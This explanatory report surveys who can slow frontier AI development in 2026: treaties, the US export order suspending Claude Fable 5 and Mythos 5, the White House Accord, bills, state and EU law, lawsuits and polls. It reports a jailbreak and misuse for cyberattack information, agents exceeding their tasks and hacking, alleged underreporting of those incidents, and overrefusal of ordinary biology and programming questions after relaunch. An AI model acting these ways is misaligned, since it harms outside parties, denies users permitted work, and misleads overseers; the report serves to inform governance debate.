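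A country can secretly break a treaty when inspectors cannot easily recognise what the treaty bans. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then built a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in institutes that also did legitimate medical research. Western governments learned the programme's true scale mainly from defectors, starting in 1989.

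Governments are close to being able to check a limit on large training runs, but not a limit on research. Scher and colleagues believe their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but accept that further advances in AI could make it less effective. They also expect that the United States would lose its lead under the agreement and that inspections could leak sensitive information.

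### What governments have agreed to

Several governments have made promises about AI safety in recent months, but none of these promises limits how fast anyone may develop it.

| Initiative | Status | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| US–China understanding, September 2026 | Agreed by Trump and Xi | Sharing information about AI dangers, and an incident hotline |
| White House accord, September 29 | Voluntary, signed by six companies | Internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards |
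| Paris Call, November 9 | Signed by six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate", and alerts about serious incidents |
| UN appeal, November 23 | Proposal | Nothing yet; a global framework with independent oversight within a year |
| Manchester Compact, November 30 | Proposal | Nothing yet; human oversight, disclosure and independent checks |

Trump and six AI companies signed a White House agreement on the safety of "super intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), its terms amounted to "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris document, while the United States, China, Google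 and Meta did not. The Paris document has no deadlines or common limits on risk.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made his appeal in a speech reported by Al Jazeera (2026). Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, announced the Manchester Compact in a statement from his office and hopes to negotiate it while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, both belong to the G20, so the compact could at least reach them. However, Burnham has so far proposed only principles and has not proposed a limit.

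The promises to share information could still be useful. If one country reported a serious incident, and this convinced the other that racing endangers the country doing it, both would have more reason to accept limits later.

### Could a deal with China hold?

Many people in Washington and in the AI industry doubt that the United States and China could agree on a slowdown. According to Condon, Trump told reporters soon after his meeting with Xi that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. If the US government believes it is winning, it has little reason to negotiate a slowdown.

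China has its own reasons to refuse. A slowdown that held everyone at their present level would preserve the American lead. Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports, so China would have to accept slower progress at the frontier while still short of chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues has the opposite problem, because the United States would lose its lead. Negotiators would have to find terms that neither side saw as a defeat.

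Others think a deal would be dangerous even if both governments signed it. American companies are subject to a free press and independent courts, and their employees publish open letters, so outsiders would have a fair chance of finding out if one of them cheated. A secret laboratory run by the Chinese military would face much less scrutiny, so the agreement might restrain only the United States. Someone who regards Chinese dominance as nearly as bad as extinction will see little reason to take that risk. Amodei shares part of this concern and favours coordination with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible".

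This objection is strong against any agreement that rests on trust or covers research that nobody can monitor, but weaker against a limit on large training runs, which each country could check for itself. A secret Chinese programme could also exist without a treaty, and American intelligence would then have fewer inspections and chip records to help find it. With a treaty, however, the United States would be moving more slowly while the programme went undetected. It could reduce the risk of falling behind by slowing only as far as its lead and its ability to detect cheating allowed. Scher and colleagues also propose building up to their full agreement in stages.

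Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped developing more advanced AI, the next developer would catch up with them in a couple of years. They propose offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining, and imposing sanctions on those that refuse.

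## Who has the legal power to slow or stop AI development now?

Until governments agree on limits, any slowdown depends on powers that companies, officials and judges already have. A developer can stop its own work at any stage, and American officials have shown that they can get a finished model taken off the market within hours. But as of early December 2026, no public authority in the United States or the European Union has a settled procedure for making a company develop AI more slowly.

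### Companies and their promises

Executives at a frontier developer can cancel a training run, stop staff from using a model or postpone a launch without anyone's permission. Directors can overrule them, although this check is weak at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of the shareholder votes. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation controls the company, and the foundation's safety and security committee can halt a release. Delaware's attorney general secured that power for the committee when OpenAI restructured in 2025. Anthropic's founders gave the right to choose most of its directors to a trust that has no financial stake in the company.

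A board may find its legal powers hard to use when employees oppose the decision. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

Leading developers have also published safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities, describe how the company will test for them and promise safeguards before it goes further. Each company writes its own framework, judges its own compliance and can change the text, as several did when they weakened earlier promises to pause. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new model to improve later ones, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This is a shorter version of the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei has proposed, and Anthropic can drop it at any time.

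In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Amodei also asks for binding laws, so the objection applies mainly to companies' voluntary promises.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's most forceful intervention so far came on Friday, June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide. Anthropic had also offered a much smaller group Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed.

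At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It switched the models off for all customers that day because, according to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, it could not practically sort people by nationality on a shared cloud service.

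The Commerce Department issued the directive under its power to control exports. American law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the country as an export, which is how the order applied to people in California. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of export controls on a specific frontier model. Congress exempted most decisions under its 2018 export control law from the usual rules on public comment and court review, so a company has little chance of a quick appeal.

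The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Reports differ about which one. The Next Web links the order to a jailbreak that a well-known figure posted on X on June 10. The industry newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout* traces the order to Amazon researchers who used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Officials may have known about both.

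Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the evidence it had heard concerned a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known flaws, which the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It also said that US and British officials and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a method that worked broadly. It argued that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow ones would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

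Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem. Officials could reasonably worry that a technique exposing minor flaws in a demonstration would expose serious ones elsewhere. Outsiders cannot tell who was right without the government's reasoning.

The government and Anthropic negotiated for just over two weeks. On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had added safeguards against the problem the Amazon researchers had found. When Fable 5 returned to customers on July 1, it passed some cybersecurity requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Users soon complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted ordinary programming.

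### Power without a settled process

The order shows that the executive branch can act faster than any legislature and place a heavy burden on a leading company. But nationality is a poor measure of danger, since an American could exploit a weakness in Fable 5 as easily as a foreigner. If Anthropic had been able to check every user's citizenship, it could have kept serving Americans without fixing the weakness.

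The order did not stop Anthropic from training models, but it affected internal use because foreign employees lost access. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so a similar order covering an unreleased model could seriously slow work on its successor. However, this would be an accidental way to control the pace, because the effect would depend on who a company had hired.

The agreement that ended the dispute also left other developers unsure what standard they had to meet. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that companies need a predictable process and warns that businesses could capture a process that lets only a few models through.

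Officials can use the same discretion to demand fewer safeguards. In February, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The label barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. People who welcomed the June order as a safety measure therefore have reason to want legal limits on how officials use such powers.

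Two days before the order, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported. This is consistent with Anthropic's objection, because the company accepts such a power if a law makes the process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The White House Accord

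The Trump administration began with a hands-off policy. In January 2025, Trump told officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Under Biden, the government had used the Defense Production Act to make companies report their largest training runs. Officials therefore lost an early source of information about the pace of development.

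A 2026 executive order restored some scrutiny by providing for voluntary government review up to 30 days before a model's release, according to the blog post *artificial intelligence policy* (2026). In practice, companies may find it hard to refuse. OpenAI gave the government a required preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July.

Trump and six companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that they agreed to set up for frontier models:

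1. The company monitors a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and tries to prevent it from breaking into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

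These layers cover training as well as release, so they reach further into development than the June order did. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to Basu, Amodei said it was only "a start". The text leaves open the possibility of later laws.

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that follows up on the accord, formally adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The companies agreed on no deadlines in September but committed to several in early December. By December 31, each company should form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards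 for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee.

The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work. An auditor who finds a serious problem can report it to the board but cannot stop a training run. The accord may still make a board's existing power more useful, because directors who receive regular reports from people outside management are more likely to learn of problems in time.

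The government has been stricter about incidents. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, the task force said companies must promptly disclose such incidents and repair the damage. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) calls the rule mandatory but notes that officials have not specified any penalties. The government could use these disclosures to decide when to intervene, but they would arrive only after something had gone wrong.

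### Three bills in Congress

Congress could give an agency lasting authority over AI development, but it has not done so. As of September 2026, members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

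*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals on frontier AI as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main power | Direct limit on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | No |
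| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approve or refuse each release | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Enforce safety standards before internal use or release | Yes |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving the government authority over the pace of development. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, to require limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. The centre could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

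Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency power to order a halt, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. At the rate METR measured, the time horizon would grow 32-fold in that time. Until the evaluators started work, the Secretary might have to decide on emergency halts without much of the information needed.

The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising the administration's current approach. Written rules might spare companies another dispute like the one in June. But a company that failed to get approval could keep using its model for research.

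Earlier versions of the FRONTIER Act aimed at uniform national standards. A bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill would have required audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that varied by developer size, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains. But none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. In September, a coalition had asked the Senate to preserve those laws and set binding federal standards, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026).

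None of the proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer. The current Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats will control both houses in the new Congress, but they would need a two-thirds majority in each to override a presidential veto.

### Amodei's principles for legislation

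Amodei's November essay proposes five elements for a frontier AI law. Developers would have to assess the risks of every frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, because even an unreleased model can be stolen or misbehave. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The other elements are embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and a way to control the pace of frontier development as a whole.

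According to Parekh, Amodei wants the government to be able to block an internal training run as well as a release. In September he had suggested setting the pace either by limiting the computing power that companies spend on capability research or by stopping models that reach a certain level of ability without adequate safeguards. He now prefers the second method because it rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh compares the result to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a run even when no disaster was imminent.

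Such a rule would cover training, a stage that existing American controls mostly miss. The agency would still have to judge what a partly trained model could do and which safeguards were good enough. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to guard against arbitrary and secretive decisions.

He would have federal law mainly set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas. He opposed a 2025 attempt to override state AI rules without a federal law to replace them. He also argues that complying with regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits.

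Anthropic's lobbying has been less ambitious. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Amodei's principles, published six weeks later, go considerably further. Whether Anthropic lobbies for these principles as hard as it did for its draft bill will be better evidence of its priorities than the essay.

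### State laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The law protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

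SB 53 therefore gives voluntary promises some legal force. But a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, and the state cannot order it to pause. The duties for individual models also start only at 10²⁶ training operations, so they may not cover a capable model trained efficiently.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed that ban and brought the act closer to California's law.

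California's legislature had gone further in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers to have a way to shut down their largest models completely before starting to train them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The requirement would have made a halt easier to carry out, without specifying when one was necessary.

State laws regulating AI training might face a constitutional challenge. An article in Lawfare argues that developers do not train a separate model for each state, so a state that changes how models are trained changes the product for the whole country. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs, even though it affected farmers in other states, but the article argues that AI is different. This argument is weaker where a company trains its models in California, because states routinely regulate what businesses do within their borders.

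The White House has also proposed a legislative framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress has not enacted it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, usually those above its compute threshold. Developers must test these models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the Commission may hear about a model before its training ends.

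Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers are stronger than California's and more clearly defined than the power the US government used in June.

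The EU AI Act applies to the European market. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on sale, and it sets no limit on how fast capabilities may rise. Article 14, on human oversight, does not cover training decisions. A developer could withdraw a model from Europe and keep using it to build the next one in the United States, though the risk of losing European customers might still persuade it to do more safety work first.

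### Two lawsuits in California

On November 12, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to freeze development of the most advanced models at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The plaintiffs, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, announced the case in Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). They want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI from independently conducting or directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

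The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets judges ban unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they are challenging practices including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. The nonprofits quote the executives' warnings of catastrophe as evidence. The day after they filed the case, no judge had ruled and no defendant had responded.

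A complete victory for the nonprofits looks unlikely, but it would slow development more than any existing regulation because most of the companies do much of their work in California. Private plaintiffs must show that the practice cost them money or property, though California's highest court has accepted that money an organisation spends responding to the practice can count. Judges can also decline to use this law to settle complex economic policy. Even a judge who agreed with the nonprofits would have to define "more capable", and the companies' own scientists do not agree on how to measure that.

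California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days later over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate monitoring and safeguards, and of obstructing his investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and calls the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, 2026, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*).

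California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The office wants the court to order changes to the company's operations and impose civil penalties, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026). The state has not yet proved these allegations. If the numbers are right, regulators who rely on voluntary disclosure have not been told about most of the incidents.

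Bonta has a better chance than the nonprofits of changing how a company works, because he accuses OpenAI of particular failures and asks for narrower remedies. He can also use the case to obtain internal documents. But public nuisance cases can be slow. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint in 2000, and the companies settled with it and nine other local governments in 2019. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner if the state shows that it will probably win and that waiting would do serious harm.

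### Who can stop what

| Holder of power | Training | Internal use | Release | Main source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company executives and boards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Their own staff and tests |
| US executive branch | No settled power | Partly, by barring foreign staff | Yes, through export controls | Previews, incident reports and intelligence |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | No | No | No | What the company shows them |
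| US Congress | Only by passing a law | Only by passing a law | Only by passing a law | Hearings and subpoenas |
| California and New York regulators | No | No, though California receives risk summaries | No, but they can seek fines | Company frameworks and incident reports |
| European Commission | No | Generally no | Yes, within the EU | Company documents and its own evaluations |
| Courts | If a claim succeeds | If a claim succeeds | If a claim succeeds | Evidence from the parties |

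## What does the public want, and how could it have a say?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but far fewer want it to stop. In a survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research from September 24 to 28, 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, roughly a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

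Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* had found much the same in February, with 63% saying so. Pew also let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Only 19% called the pace about right and 2% too slow, so the "not sure" option seems to have drawn people from those two answers rather than from "too quickly".

The gap between Democrats and Republicans may be growing. In early June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. President Trump had by then opposed slowing down, which may have changed some Republicans' minds. The results may also differ because the two pollsters choose and question people differently.

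### Slow down, pause or stop?

Support for slower development depends heavily on the choices that pollsters offer. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave adults four options for what American companies should do. A Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, described in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), offered a choice between pausing development and continuing it for the sake of AI's benefits. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a halt, asked adults about a pause until developers prove their systems safe.

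| Poll | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |
| Politico, September 2026 | A pause, because AI is now advanced enough | 48% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Slowing down, as one of four options | 47% |
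| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stopping until safety can be evaluated, as one of four options | 30% |

Many people who would accept a pause probably prefer a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of how a question's wording affects support for a ban. The institute asked 1,007 likely voters in June to choose between pairs of policies. A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. These results are consistent, because voters can rank standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. But a campaigner could quote either result alone and mislead people about how much the public wants a ban.

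The institute's wording probably raised support for the standards option. The description of that option mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, while the option without regulation put all responsibility for illegal activity on users. The institute also recruited people from online panels that anyone can join, which makes its exact percentages less reliable than those from a random sample. When it asked people whether they agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it, 82% said yes. Respondents didn't have to give anything up to agree, and some tend to agree with any statement put to them.

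### When the question mentions China

Mentioning China does not always reduce support for caution. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports that in a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 poll by Change Research that put the trade-off more directly to 2,702 registered voters. Most chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

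Politico's respondents were less willing to accept that trade-off. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. The difference may lie in what the pollsters proposed, since "careful development" and "stricter rules" sound compatible with keeping up, whereas slowing down does not.

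Most Americans do want their country to lead in AI. Gallup found in 2025 that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found a similar total of 77%, made up of 43% who called American leadership extremely or very important and 34% who called it somewhat important. People aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely as those under 30 to give it high importance. Older voters were also the most worried about AI in the AI Policy Institute's poll, so many of the people most worried about AI also care most about the United States leading in it.

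*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that when adults in the AP-NORC poll rated each goal separately, about 8 in 10 thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

### Opinion in other countries

Few surveys outside the United States include direct questions about pace. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries about regulation, a related but separate question. Support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States, a little lower in Germany and Brazil, and lowest in South Africa and India, where it was still substantial.

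The researchers also asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary policies whose features varied at random, to find out which features affected their choices. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred rules under government authority to rules that left companies in charge.

People can welcome a technology and still want the government to supervise it, so Chinese support for regulation does not necessarily mean that people there want less AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents and 80% of Indonesians thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans and 36% of people in the Netherlands.

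### What polls cannot settle

People who say AI is moving too fast may be thinking of how it is used, such as chatbots in schools, rather than how quickly companies train new models. In an early 2026 Fox News poll, about 6 in 10 registered voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly, almost the same share as in polls about its development. A company could slow its frontier research for a year without those voters noticing a difference.

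None of these pollsters asked how long a delay should last, or how many years people would wait for a cure in return for a given fall in the risk of catastrophe. A government would need both figures. The answers also don't show how much people care. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI came last on a list of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. Alex Bores, a New York politician who campaigns for AI regulation, had the poll commissioned for his new organisation. He had reason to hope for a higher ranking, which makes the result more credible.

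People also disagree about who should act. Voters in Gold's report wanted the public to decide the future of AI, not billionaires in Silicon Valley. But in the Fox News poll, 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, and in AP-NORC's poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle it well. Even more Americans, 74% in Quinnipiac's poll, had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies.

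### The argument from consent

If frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, people who never use it share the danger and cannot opt out. That is a reason to give the public a say, whatever the public would choose. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that decisions binding everyone must be made "with everyone in the room". The 2025 statement on superintelligence demanded strong public buy-in for a similar reason.

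Doctors need a patient's consent before they try an experimental treatment, but nobody could collect consent from 8.2 billion people. If one refusal were enough to stop a project, no government could build a power station. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a weaker test: people may be exposed to a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Road traffic arguably passes, since most people gain from travel and elected governments make the rules. The case for frontier AI is weaker, because there are hardly any rules for it and Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives.

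The argument about consent also applies to delay. A patient with an incurable disease has not consented to wait for a treatment that faster research might have produced. Supporters of a slowdown can reply that building something dangerous imposes a risk, while declining to build it only withholds a benefit. Many people accept that distinction, but it is less convincing when a government stops a company from building something. The need for consent is therefore a reason for a public decision, but it does not by itself justify a slow pace.

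Critics doubt that the public knows enough to decide. Pew found that 36% of Americans believe China is ahead in AI and only 12% believe the United States is, whereas the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is ahead by four to eight months. Errors like that could easily change someone's view of a slowdown. But *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation, so ignorance is probably not the main reason for public caution. Part of the decision is how much danger to accept for how much benefit, and engineers have no special authority on that.

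A national vote would also leave out most of the people affected. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and future generations cannot vote anywhere. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who can advise public bodies but not overrule them. These exclusions are a good reason to doubt that American voters could consent on the world's behalf, and an even better reason to doubt that the managers of a few American companies could.

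Majorities have misjudged technologies before. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought that conceiving babies in a laboratory was against God's will. Soon after the first such baby was born in 1978, most approved. If the earlier majority had been able to impose a permanent ban, millions of people might never have been born. A limit that expires unless legislators renew it would reduce the harm from such a mistake, although it could not help people who died while it was in force. Majorities can also underestimate a danger, and they could not correct that mistake by voting again after a catastrophe.

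### Should companies set their own speed?

Karpf thinks not, even though he believes Amodei means what he writes. He argues that Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". In Karpf's view, all of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make its rivals adopt testing it already does. He also thinks Anthropic could revise the proposals whenever they got in its way.

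Karpf's most specific objection concerns the evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside companies. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn the same and the money comes from Anthropic's investors, they are hardly independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. A public levy on all developers could pay evaluators without letting any one company control their salaries, but it would not stop them from hoping for a job at a company they assess. Preventing that would require a mandatory waiting period before they could join one.

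The companies say they agree with him on the principle. Altman has written that AI labs should not make the key decisions alone. He also expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and international agencies to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Anthropic's leaders want people outside AI companies to take part in open deliberation about a pause, according to an article by two University of Galway computer scientists, republished by Stuff. Amodei has also asked for binding laws, so Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself.

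However, none of these statements lets anyone outside the companies decide. Altman does not specify who would judge that a problem had been solved, and OpenAI keeps that judgement until a government takes it over. A developer's commitment in advance to obey an outside decision it might dislike would be better evidence of the companies' intentions.

### Would rules on pace protect the leaders?

Some opponents of regulation think the companies want it because it would keep competitors out, a problem economists call regulatory capture. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that generic drugmakers can't enter the market. Reason, a libertarian magazine, gave a similar warning in 2025 about calls for regulation from Amodei and Altman.

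Suppose, using invented figures, that testing and reporting cost every developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half of its revenue.

Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes rules that cover the large companies at the frontier instead of particular models or uses. Start-ups would then be exempt until they became large, though the prospect of those costs might discourage some from growing.

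Limits on pace also differ in whom they favour. A leading company that asks to freeze all developers at their current levels might be protecting its position. This is less clear if it asks for a common ceiling on capability, since rivals could catch up. Open-weight developers have the strongest grounds for concern, because they could never pass a safety test that depends on the developer being able to monitor users and withdraw the model, even if nobody intended a ban.

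### Elections and legislatures

American voters had a chance to influence AI policy in the midterm elections of November 2026. Ortutay and Sanders report that the data centres behind AI projects had become a prominent issue in major races. But a vote against a local data centre is at most an indirect vote on the pace of frontier research, because a company can move that research elsewhere. Many people also trust neither party on AI, so it is hard to interpret a vote for either one as an instruction about pace.

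Bores is the closest thing to a test case. He sponsored New York's RAISE Act, became a leading target of the AI industry's political spending, and lost his race for Congress. His defeat could have had many causes, but it may well make other candidates more careful about challenging the industry.

Elections have given the public some results, since state legislators passed the only binding American rules on frontier developers, but they are slow. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November 2026, it will grow about a hundredfold in the two years between congressional elections. Legislatures can move faster after a shock. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and many members had no time to read it. An AI law written that quickly might well be strict, but few people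 would have thought it through.

### Protest and the Pope's encyclical

Protesters can gather within days. A photograph with Ortutay and Sanders' article shows a small group holding signs for AI restrictions outside New York's City Hall on October 5, 2026, before a council hearing on AI safety. The movement is tiny compared with the campaign to freeze the nuclear arms race, which brought around a million people to New York in June 1982. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the following year, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a class of missiles only in 1987, and historians still argue over how much the protests contributed.

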